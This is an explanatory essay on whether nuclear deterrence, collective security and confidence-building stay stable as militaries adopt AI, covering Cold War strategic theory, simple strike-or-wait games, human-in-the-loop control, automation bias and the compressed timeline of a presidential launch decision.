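# Deterrence Stability and Collective Security in AI-Accelerated Crises

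## What are deterrence, collective security and confidence-building?

Deterrence, collective security and confidence-building are three approaches to preventing war between states. Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing opponents that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Under collective security, all members of a group promise to act together against any member that commits aggression. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, that reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on nuclear deterrence and added confidence-building measures over time. Armed forces have since begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for attacks, advise commanders and steer vehicles. Researchers disagree about whether deterrence can stay stable under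 those conditions, and about whether the other approaches could partly replace it.

### A warning satellite fails

On 18 October 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union flooded the sensors of an American satellite over the Indian Ocean that watched Soviet missile silos for the heat of a launch. The light was 10 to 1,000 times as strong as a launch would have been. Five such incidents followed within weeks, at least one of them lasting more than four hours, and in November two other American satellites had similar trouble. *Blinding Satellites* (2004), a post on Arms Control Wonk by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, reproduces the trade-press reports of the time. Many in the Department of Defense first thought the Soviets were experimenting with lasers. By early January the Pentagon was pointing instead to breaks in Soviet gas pipelines, which can cause fires that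 give off enough infrared light to blind a sensor. The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* later described further blindings, including one in late 1982, and officials did not suspect laser weapons in any of them.

In 1975 officials had about eleven weeks to work this out, with no nuclear crisis under way, and they might need longer today. The defunct American spy satellite USA 32 broke apart in September 2026, and the cause was still unknown two weeks later. A leading theory was a ruptured battery or fuel tank, according to Live Science's *An American Cold War-era spy satellite just exploded above Earth*. There was no evidence of a weapon, but it was too soon to rule one out, and tracing the fragments to a cause could take months or years. A Chinese satellite launched in March 2026 also broke up for unknown reasons, leaving at least 43 trackable pieces, as Mediasat's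 *Chinese satellite Yaogan-50 (02) breaks up into 43 fragments* (2026) reported.

The same doubt can arise between partners. Russian ballistic missiles struck Kyiv on the night of 19 October 2026, and Ukraine received no American alert before the first wave. From Kyiv, a technical fault would have looked much the same as a decision to withhold the alert. Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned a software glitch a few nights earlier and denied that Washington had paused its intelligence sharing, according to Fakti's *Marco Rubio: Software glitch affected Kiev system*. Babel's *The US Secretary of State says there may have been problems* noted earlier reports that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence over Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries.

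American early-warning satellites are dual-use: they detect nuclear attacks and cue defences against conventional missiles. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) describes how this could escalate a conventional war between two nuclear powers. If American defences were stopping Russian conventional missiles aimed at Europe, Russia might attack the warning system to get its missiles through. The United States could mistake that attack for preparation for a limited nuclear strike on its homeland. Acton also observed that the United States depends on a fairly small number of very capable warning systems, so the loss of even one would matter. The Space Force has since retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era Defense Support Program and is preparing to field a new warning architecture, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last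 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

A president who relied on deterrence would try to keep the rival expecting ruinous retaliation, perhaps by sending submarines to sea, dispersing bombers and warning that any attack on the remaining satellites would bring a response. Under collective security, the government would take the matter to all the member states, which would try to establish whether anyone had attacked the satellite and then act jointly against any attacker. A president who relied on confidence-building would call the rival on the hotline, ask for an explanation, offer tracking data and avoid moving forces in ways that could look like preparation for a strike. These responses conflict. Dispersing bombers, for example, protects them but alarms the rival that confidence-building is meant to reassure.

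### How deterrence works and how it fails

Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm an aggressor in return, while deterrence by denial makes aggression less likely to succeed. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, distinguishes the two by target. Denial disrupts the aggressor's military forces ("guns"), and punishment damages what its civilians value ("butter"). Either could protect satellites. American policy has leaned on punishment. Acton notes that the first Trump administration, in its Nuclear Posture Review, threatened to consider nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Denial would mean something like orbiting many cheaper satellites, so that an attacker would gain very little by blinding one.

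No defence against a large nuclear missile attack is good enough for deterrence to rely mainly on denial, so major nuclear powers deter each other mostly by threatening punishment. That threat requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, a graduate student's commentary, explains that an aggressor has more incentive to strike first if it believes the defender lacks this capability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, even if it fears war. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to expand or change its forces in response to the other. Strategic stability combines the two, although the term has other meanings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026), for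 example, uses it to mean a balance that both sides perceive as stable, so that any war would be deliberate.

A state's precautions can create new dangers through the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, defined as the tendency of policies that increase one state's security to decrease that of others. In American University's example, Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in the 1900s set off a naval race with Germany that lasted until the First World War. Neither side has to be aggressive for this to happen. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's work, credits him with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

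Scholars disagree about how far states can escape the security dilemma. Jervis argued that its force varies, and that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete. If Rosato is right, confidence-building can make the competition less dangerous but probably cannot end it.

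War can begin in several ways, which need different remedies. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Its leaders might decide, for example, that the dark satellite is the enemy's opening move. In a preventive attack, a state strikes because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. A government might attack this year because it thinks its rival will be able to track all of its mobile missiles within five years. Inadvertent escalation happens when deliberate acts increase the violence because they affect the opponent in a way nobody intended. Acton's Russian scenario is an example, since Moscow means to attack the satellite but not to signal a nuclear strike.

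Accidental escalation results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. The world came close to it in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. A hotline is useful against errors and misread intentions, but much less so against a government that has decided to fight now because it expects to be weaker later.

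### Collective security, alliances and assurance

In a collective security system, members promise to act against any member that commits aggression, and the agreement names no enemy in advance. Members of an alliance such as NATO promise to defend one another against attack from outside, so "collective defence" is a more accurate name for such an alliance. If the United States and Russia both belonged to a working collective security system, the other members would have to help whichever of them was attacked, whereas NATO's members owe Russia no such help.

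Walt (2025), a Harvard scholar of international relations, considers the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, the best illustration of the traditional idea of collective security. In *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, he doubts that states will agree on who the aggressor is, or that major powers will take on the burden of stopping a strong aggressor when their own interests are not at stake. An unexplained satellite failure would raise the first problem, since members cannot act against an attacker they cannot identify. Walt is somewhat more positive about "security regimes", in which rivals agree to limit their competition in narrow, specific ways, as in the SALT and START arms-control treaties.

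Assurance means convincing another state that nobody will attack or exploit it if it shows restraint. Every deterrent threat needs some of it, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. In the satellite crisis, a state could try to assure its rival by promising to leave the rival's command posts alone, and the rival would look for visible evidence that the promise was sincere.

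A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, observation or a hotline, that reduces the risk of misunderstanding leading to war. Horowitz writes that states developed these tools during the Cold War because even adversaries shared an interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. They require far less trust than collective security does, because even a government that deeply distrusts its rival benefits from knowing in advance that a missile launch is a test.

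### Military uses of AI

The uses of AI that matter most here are sensor analysis, decision support, autonomous vehicles and cyber operations. In sensor analysis, software searches data from satellites, radars and other instruments for patterns such as the heat of a launch or the outline of a missile truck. Most current systems learn these patterns from examples, which is a serious limitation for nuclear warning. There is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, as Horowitz points out, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones.

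Decision-support systems give predictions or recommendations to a person who then decides. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish them from automated self-defence, in which a machine both calculates and carries out the response. Commercial developers are already supplying the military market. In November 2024 Anthropic joined the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. A month later OpenAI partnered with the defence start-up Anduril on work that includes air defence. Erskine and Miller predict that AI will inevitably contribute directly to decisions about going to war, but the contribution they describe so far is indirect, through collecting and analysing intelligence.

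Autonomous vehicles operate without a crew and make some choices without an operator. Most are drones for surveillance or conventional attack, but Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle whose readiness analysts dispute. The United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber. AI can also help to break into computer networks or defend them. American University's commentary warns that leaders who doubt the integrity of their own nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to decide on and order nuclear use) might lash out in a crisis. Erskine and Miller suggest that an automated reply to a cyber attack could also start a war.

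Writers on these systems often sort them by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Suppose software detects what may be a missile launch. An officer in the loop decides whether to pass on the alarm. An officer on the loop has perhaps thirty seconds to cancel an alarm that will otherwise go out automatically. With nobody in or on the loop, the alarm goes out and may set off further automatic steps.

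In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The promise rules out fully automating those actions, but it cannot guarantee that the human will exercise judgement. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Petrov's presence in the loop mattered in 1983 because he disbelieved the screen, but an officer whose software had been right a thousand times might trust it.

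### The argument that AI undermines deterrence

The advocacy group CWPS (2025) makes the case in its boldest form. Secure second-strike forces once made deterrence stable, the group argues, but cheap drones and AI are dissolving that balance and will leave governance as the only source of stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, is more cautious but shares many of the same worries. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

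1. Deterrence holds in a crisis only while leaders have time to judge what is happening, can read the opponent's signals and have retaliatory forces that would survive a first strike.
2. AI reduces the time. It speeds up conventional fighting, and the fear of losing quickly pushes states towards launch on warning, which means launching retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.
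3. AI makes signals harder to read. A move by an autonomous vehicle or a cyber defence system may reflect no leader's decision, and the opponent cannot easily tell.
4. AI makes retaliatory forces less survivable by helping to find mobile missiles and submarines, or at least makes leaders fear that it does.
5. Better equipment and procedures cannot make good these losses.
6. States therefore need another framework, whether collective security, assurance or confidence-building, to replace deterrence or to supplement it.

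Steps 2 to 4 make claims about technology and behaviour that each face a serious counterargument. Horowitz argues that faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time, and that finding a mobile missile does not mean an attacker can destroy it, because the missile can move while the attacker relays its position and fires. The roundtable's introduction, though pessimistic overall, allows that AI could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise. A study by the Atlantic Council and the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist predicts that states will continue to judge an attack by its effects, whether or not AI was involved, but it also finds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception. Horowitz thinks there is still too little evidence for an empirical conclusion either way.

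The steps also depend on one another. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, because a government that can still retaliate after an attack has little need to automate its decision. If that is right, step 4 matters more than step 2, and a state with secure submarines could tolerate a good deal of speed elsewhere.

Step 5 is easy to overlook, but someone could accept every step before it and conclude only that nuclear powers should buy sturdier satellites and slow down their procedures. The difficulty with step 6 is that any replacement for deterrence would have to work under the same conditions that had weakened it. An assembly of states trying to find out who blinded a satellite needs time and readable evidence as much as a president does. This objection applies less to confidence-building measures, because states can agree on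 them before a crisis and without giving up their deterrent forces.

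## When is nuclear deterrence stable?

In the late 1950s, many Western politicians and commentators believed that nuclear deterrence was more or less automatic, because each superpower could destroy the other and so neither would dare to attack. Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the American research organisation RAND Corporation, called this belief wrong and terribly dangerous in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He objected that even a large force may lack a second-strike capability, without which it does not deter.

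Wohlstetter criticised the journalist Richard Rovere for writing that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads on missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would arrive, but Wohlstetter put the chance of any one bomber surviving such an attack, even in a very strong shelter, at about one in a million. Survival is only one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that may be in shelters. Failure at any one of these is enough to prevent effective retaliation. Submarines survive well, for example, but an attacker can jam the long-distance communications that carry their orders.

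Wohlstetter also rejected the idea that the prospect of retaliation always makes an attack irrational, because leaders also weigh the risk of not striking. If Soviet leaders were losing a war on their borders, or feared revolt in their satellite states, a surprise attack might look like the smaller risk. They might be more tempted if they expected to lose far fewer than the 20 million people their country had lost in the Second World War. In his worst case, as in a Western gunfight, shooting first would be the only reasonable hope of staying alive. He warned that the United States might at times in the 1960s be unable to deter an attack. This forecast has held up less well than his distinction between striking first and striking second. No attack came, either because the precautions were good enough or because he had overestimated the Soviet willingness to gamble.

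### A game of waiting and striking

A small game shows how much the distinction matters. Two states in a crisis can each wait or strike. If both wait, each scores 0. If only one strikes, it destroys most of its rival's weapons but suffers some retaliation, so it scores −20 and its rival scores −100. If both strike together, each scores −60. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

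Let *p* be the probability that one state assigns to the other striking. Waiting is worth −100*p* on average, and striking is worth −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −20 − 40*p*. Striking is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/3. Both states prefer peace, which is 20 points better than even a successful first strike. But a state that sees a 40 per cent chance of attack will strike, because it loses 36 points on average by striking and 40 by waiting.

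Now suppose both sides have survivable forces, such as submarines hidden at sea. Striking first brings heavy retaliation and scores −80, striking together scores −95, and suffering a first strike still scores −100. Striking is now worth −80 − 15*p*, which beats waiting only when *p* exceeds 80/85, or about 0.94.

| | Vulnerable forces | Survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Strike while the rival waits | −20 | −80 |
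| Both strike | −60 | −95 |
| Wait while the rival strikes | −100 | −100 |
| Striking is better if *p* exceeds | 1/3 | about 0.94 |

Both thresholds follow from a formula in a footnote to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which compares the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. With vulnerable forces, those losses are 20 and 40, so a state should strike once the odds of an enemy attack exceed 1 to 2. With survivable forces, they are 80 and 5, so the odds must exceed 16 to 1. Survivable forces greatly increase the loss from a mistaken attack and also reduce the loss from mistakenly waiting.

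Ellsberg, who was also at RAND, used a slightly simpler version of the same calculation in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called the threshold the "critical risk". He stressed that the value of peace can also change, for example when a government is losing a limited war or facing an uprising at home. If "both wait" falls from 0 to −10 in the vulnerable game, the threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/5. If it falls to −20, peace is no better than a successful first strike, and even the slightest fear of attack makes striking first the better choice. The same fall in the survivable game lowers the threshold only from 0.94 to 0.92, so secure forces reduce the risk of a first strike made out of desperation as well as one made out of fear.

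A state can make a rival less likely to attack by protecting its own retaliatory forces, which raises the rival's threshold, or through assurance, which lowers the rival's estimate of *p*. A badly chosen weapon can lower the threshold and raise the estimate. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy them on the ground, so the missiles would add little to retaliation, but they would be very useful in an American first strike. Moscow would have more reason to expect an attack, which would raise its estimate of *p*, and more to lose by waiting, which would lower its threshold. If the missiles worsened the Soviet score for suffering a first strike from −100 to −140, the Soviet threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/5.

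This reasoning changed what some strategists wanted from arms control. Schelling argued that a weapon that can hurt only people, and not the other side's striking force, gives its owner no reason to shoot first. Weapons that can find and destroy other weapons are the provocative ones. He compared rival powers to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same logic, a rich power might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, and a high treaty limit on missiles might be safer than a low one, because a cheater would have to hide more missiles to gain a decisive advantage.

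In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005), Schelling presented such cooperation with potential enemies as part of military policy, not a renunciation of it. He and Morton Halperin developed the approach in their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The approach is uncomfortable because it protects missiles and leaves cities exposed. Schelling wondered whether such measures were a first step towards disarmament or an admission that nothing better than mutual deterrence was available.

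Some fear that AI will make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, which would move countries from the right-hand column of the table towards the left. How far AI could move them is a separate question. But the gap between 0.94 and 1/3 is large, so a country's force could become much less secure before a rival had reason to strike on a modest suspicion.

### How fear feeds on itself

In both versions of the game, *p* is given, but in a real crisis it depends partly on what each side believes about the other's fears. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to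 shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on without end.

Schelling found that, contrary to intuition, a small initial fear does not grow with each round of this between two fully calculating players. Fear changes their decisions only when the danger passes a threshold, which is 1/3 in the vulnerable game. Suppose that each side has a 10 per cent chance of attacking through madness or error, and that both know these figures. Each side can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, so fear adds nothing to the original risk. If one side's chance of attacking by error is instead 40 per cent, its rival strikes first for protection. The error-prone side foresees this and decides to strike too, so a 40 per cent risk of attack becomes a certainty.

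The gradual spiral appears when people react to danger by becoming more likely to shoot. The householder does this out of nervousness, but governments that rely on warning systems can do it while behaving rationally. Each side must decide how much evidence of an attack it needs before it retaliates. When an attack seems more likely, it accepts weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. This gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

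Whether such a spiral settles or runs away depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that each side would attack by mistake 5 per cent of the time if it felt perfectly safe, and that fear adds half of the other side's probability of attacking to its own. Both probabilities climb from 5 per cent and settle at 10 per cent. With the same 5 per cent starting rate, if fear adds nine-tenths of the other side's probability, they settle at 50 per cent, well past the threshold of 1/3. If fear adds the whole probability, they never settle. In Schelling's more general model, the balance is stable only if the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, come to less than one.

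This makes the standard of evidence a natural subject for an agreement, but he saw that inspectors who can look at a radar station cannot easily tell how long its officers will wait to be sure. A software system's alarm threshold would be just as hard to inspect, and its owner could change it overnight.

### The option of backing down

The game so far has left out the option to back down, which governments usually have. The political scientist Robert Powell, who modelled nuclear crises mathematically, argued that this option can keep a crisis stable even when there is a large advantage in striking first. A leader who fears an attack can abandon a blockade or a claim to territory instead of launching missiles or waiting. Backing down is humiliating, but starting a nuclear war is normally much worse.

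If a state in the vulnerable game can also end the crisis by making a concession that costs 30 points, it should wait while *p* is below 0.3 and concede when *p* is higher. Striking is never the best choice, because it beats waiting only when *p* is above 1/3, and by then it costs more than 33 points on average. A first strike could be the best choice only if conceding cost more than about 33 points. With survivable forces, that threshold is about 94 points, so almost any concession would be better than attacking.

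This argument depends on the concession being bearable and actually ending the danger. Schelling thought that war could start because both sides had committed themselves to positions they would not abandon, especially if backing down would leave them militarily vulnerable even for a moment. A government that recalls its bombers has to trust that the enemy will not attack at that moment. For some leaders, conceding may also mean losing far more than 33. Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders who feared that revolt would spread from the satellites to Russia itself, and such leaders might have expected to lose everything by giving way.

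Powell's argument is still a strong reason not to infer from a first-strike advantage alone that a crisis will lead to war. It suggests looking for crises in which retreat is intolerable or comes too late. Speed can make retreat come too late because a government needs time to decide to give way, communicate the decision and persuade the enemy to believe it. If fighting moves too quickly for that, leaders face the game with only two choices again.

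### Making threats credible and keeping them safe

If every government would rather give way than fight a nuclear war, it is hard to see how any of them could frighten another into giving way. A threat to destroy an enemy over a minor provocation is difficult to believe when carrying it out would also destroy the country that made it. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He described a driver who has picked up a hitchhiker and finds a gun pointed at him. The driver can hardly persuade the hitchhiker that he will deliberately crash the car, but he can press the accelerator to the floor and keep it there until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The speed puts both of them in real danger, so the threat works even if the hitchhiker doubts that the driver would crash on purpose.

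States do something similar when they put forces on alert or begin a limited war, because neither side can be certain of keeping events under control. If all-out war means a loss of 100 points, a 1-in-20 chance of it is an expected loss of 5, which is enough to discourage an aggressor who hopes to gain 3 or 4. If the aggressor goes ahead anyway, the defender still has a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding all-out war. On this view, Western forces in Europe were like a series of trip wires rather than a single one, and tripping any of them might or might not have led to all-out war.

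The threat works only if the danger is real, and Schelling accepted that making it too safe could weaken it. Making threats credible therefore conflicts with avoiding accidents. Taking risks can also raise the rival's estimate of *p*. If both sides' forces are vulnerable, a state that pushes that estimate from 25 to 35 per cent provokes the strike it was trying to prevent. If both sides' forces are survivable, they have much more room to take such risks, though the chance of an accident is no less real.

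Safeguards against accidental launch weaken some threats more than others. A promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack on one's own cities is fairly believable even if nothing is left to chance, so the safeguards barely weaken it. Wohlstetter observed that a protected force gives both powers every inducement to reduce the risk of accidents. Chance matters most for threats made on behalf of allies or in response to small attacks, because carrying out those threats would be hardest to justify.

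Stable nuclear deterrence may also encourage violence on a smaller scale. If two states are confident that no quarrel between them will turn into a nuclear war, each has less to fear from fighting or bullying the other. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. In the terms used above, a small attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to all-out war gives the attacker an expected loss of 0.1 points, compared with 5 points if the chance is one in twenty. By 1958 Wohlstetter thought it beyond question that strategic deterrence could not answer limited provocations, and he wanted more spending on conventional forces to answer them.

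Yet he also called limited war between major powers "explosive" and thought that every skirmish between them raised the danger of a general war. If so, this danger partly offsets the paradox, because an aggressor can never be confident that a small war will stay small. The two halves of the argument are hard to separate using historical evidence, because a nuclear power that refrains from a small attack may have feared escalation, feared losing, or never wanted to attack.

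By the same reasoning, automation that made escalation harder to predict would discourage some small attacks but make general war more likely. Most people would be worse off. A government that felt weak in conventional forces might still want such automation, much as Schelling expected the side in danger of losing a limited war to resort to creating shared risk.

### Rational leaders, two players and shared ideas

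All of this assumes that leaders weigh costs and probabilities consistently. Schelling defended the assumption as productive for building theory, but warned that the results might be either a good approximation of reality or a caricature. He did not think of governments as single minds, since what a government decides in a hurry may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished and how forcefully particular advisers speak. Ellsberg gave several reasons why the Soviet Union might attack even when American estimates showed that waiting was better for Moscow: the estimates could be wrong, circumstances could shift, and leaders could act on impulse or subordinates without permission. He proposed making an attack look much worse than waiting, not just slightly worse, so that modest errors would not change the choice and the other side would take more care to avoid accidents.

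A wide margin helps less if leaders misjudge the crisis from the start. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile and more coordinated than they are. They also find it hard to believe that anyone could feel threatened by their own state. In the game, the two sides then work from different values of *p* without knowing it. A president who does not intend to attack may assume that the rival puts the danger at 5 per cent, and order an alert as a precaution. If the rival's estimate was already 30 per cent, the alert could push it past 1/3. Leaders can make this mistake without being irrational in the ordinary sense, and honest leaders who know their own intentions are especially likely to make it.

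A third player makes stability harder to judge. If a state has two rivals and thinks each has an independent 20 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one will attack is 36 per cent. That is above the two-player threshold of 1/3, although neither rival reaches it alone. But striking one rival doesn't remove the threat from the other and may leave the attacker weaker against it, so the threshold is no longer reliable. Schelling noted that two states have less reason to relax their alert systems when they must also watch for attacks from elsewhere. He also mentioned work by the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns on a mischievous third party that tries to start a war between two others through an act whose perpetrator is unclear. With China's arsenal growing quickly, the two-player case describes the world less well than it did in 1960.

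*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) challenges the less visible assumption that both sides mean the same thing by deterrence. The Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence centres on the threat of a response, whereas the Russian idea includes acting beforehand to limit what an opponent can do. Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine formally introduced the concept of "strategic deterrence", which covers military and non-military measures in peace and war. A 2024 decree on nuclear deterrence calls for keeping the adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Russian military thinkers also value "reflexive control", which means shaping what opponents see and believe so that their own reasoning leads them to the choice Russia wants.

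Zatsepina argues that Western analysts often read their own logic into Russian behaviour. For example, some think Russia wants smaller nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in the American arsenal and leave Washington without a proportionate reply. Zatsepina draws on the specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who find no such idea in Russian doctrine. They see these weapons as a way for Russia to keep its options open in a regional war where American interests are limited.

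Software could make such misreadings harder to notice. Suppose Western analysts train a system to estimate the chance of a Russian attack, and label past Russian behaviour using Western ideas of what counts as a threat. In a crisis, Russia jams some satellites and disperses missiles to restrain its opponent. The system classifies this as preparation for an attack and raises its estimate from 10 to 40 per cent. Officers see a number that looks objective but not the assumption behind it, and specialists who might question it have little time to do so. A Russian system built on Russian assumptions could misread Western moves in the same way. In 2021, experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre called for AI to support decisions on the use of strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final decision.

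The argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. One objection is that people already misread foreign doctrines without computers, so software adds a new danger only if it makes the error faster, more persuasive or harder to correct. Another comes from scholars who hope that AI could run through more scenarios and help leaders understand an adversary's motives. Zatsepina replies that the stabilising uses of AI depend on transparency and trust that the nuclear powers lack. That is a fair answer for shared uses, but a government could test its own software against rival interpretations of Russian doctrine without trusting Moscow.

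The contrast between the two traditions may also be too sharp. Schelling was recommending uncertainty and deliberate risk to American readers in 1960, and a Russian strategist would find much of his advice familiar. The two sides seem more likely to misread particular signals than to reason in wholly different ways. Such a misreading would matter most between states with vulnerable forces, where a jump from 10 to 40 per cent crosses the threshold. If their forces were survivable, waiting would still be much better than striking, even after the same error.

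### Deterrence or luck?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Kenneth Waltz credited the weapons themselves. He argued that their effects are so terrible and so easy to foresee that leaders become cautious, and in 1988 he wrote that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states approaches zero. Others credit luck. A 2014 Chatham House study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, cited in Zatsepina's article, examined a series of near misses and concluded that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use had been higher than people had thought. The case for luck is strongest where the outcome depended on one person. If an officer more trusting of the warning system had been on duty instead of Petrov in 1983, the night might have ended differently, even though deterrence would have been just as strong.

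The absence of nuclear war is, on its own, weak evidence for either side. Schelling remarked that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to conclude that the game is safe. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the annual chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent, the probability of avoiding one throughout that period would have been about 46 per cent, compared with about 93 per cent if the annual chance had been 0.1 per cent. The record is thus only twice as likely under the lower risk, although that risk is ten times smaller. The record is strong evidence against an annual risk as high as 5 per cent, which would have left about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

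Near misses are evidence of danger, but defenders of deterrence can fairly reply that something or someone stopped each one, sometimes by design rather than luck. In the 1950s the American air force adopted a "fail-safe" procedure: bombers that took off on an uncertain warning would turn back unless they received a definite order to continue. Wohlstetter contrasted this with sending bombers towards their targets with instructions to continue unless recalled. Under that arrangement, a broken radio could have started a war, and repeated false alarms would eventually have made one almost certain.

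Deterrence and luck protect against somewhat different dangers. Fear of retaliation can explain why no leader has deliberately ordered a nuclear attack. It cannot by itself prevent a faulty computer or a confused subordinate from starting one, and Wohlstetter warned that the alertness needed to deter a deliberate attack adds to the risk of an accidental one. Deterrence as states have practised it therefore seems to rely partly on luck, even if deterrence is the main reason nuclear war has been avoided. How much luck was needed is hard to establish while many records remain secret. An AI system trained on the public record would have many examples of crises that ended peacefully but few of the hidden errors that nearly led to war.

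## What happens when leaders have less time to decide?

A missile from a Russian silo would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast about 15. The president would have far less time to choose a response, because officers must detect and assess the attack before the decision and send any order to the launch crews afterward. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American sequence minute by minute. Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in silos ready to fire within minutes, and became one of the most persistent critics of that practice.

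### From detection to launch order

The times below run from the moment a Russian land-based missile leaves its silo.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
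| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and confirms his or her identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check that the order is authentic |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

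On this schedule the president has at most seven minutes to deliberate. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that in some situations the briefing may last only 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less to deliberate and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimated that two or three minutes would remain at best, after subtracting the time needed to assess the warning and get the missiles out of their silos. The president may also have to decide without advisers. Blair wrote that during real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, key advisers were often not notified in time, and sometimes none joined the call.

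A submarine attack would leave the president no time to deliberate. The steps before deliberation take ten minutes and those between the decision and the first launch take five, which uses up the whole 15-minute flight. Officers would have to shorten or skip a step to give the president any time. Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, faced a similar shortage of time on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon phoned him at four in the morning to say that a warning system had detected a submarine missile off Oregon. He reported that the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

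Leaders face a deadline because an attack could destroy the missiles in silos and the command system. Submarines at sea can wait for months, as Blair pointed out, but someone has to be alive to give them an order and able to transmit it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), which Congress requested, therefore describes an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time.

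### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American officers regularly dealt with doubtful warnings. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, told their Senate committee that between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four times in that period did they go on to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders and sets off precautions such as preparing aircraft for take-off. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, the missile attack conference, which includes the president. The main safeguard was to cross-check satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, against radars, which track the missile itself.

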